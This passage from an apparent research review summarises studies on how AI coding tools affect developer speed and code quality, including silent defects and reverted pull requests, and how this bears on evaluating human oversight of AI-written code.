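Findings differ more widely on how AI affects the time it takes to write code. He et al. cite controlled experiments in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and a field experiment in which it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* notes that randomised field experiments have also produced conflicting results. He et al. suggest that familiarity with the tools and the age of the codebase explain part of the difference, since the gains in their company grew over months and were small in older repositories. Testing an oversight procedure for an afternoon on new code could similarly mislead a team about how it would perform over months or on older code.

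Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 39% of silent defects in short Python tasks, but none of these field studies reports a comparable figure. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks. These results are some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but a silent defect can easily stay hidden for longer than two weeks.
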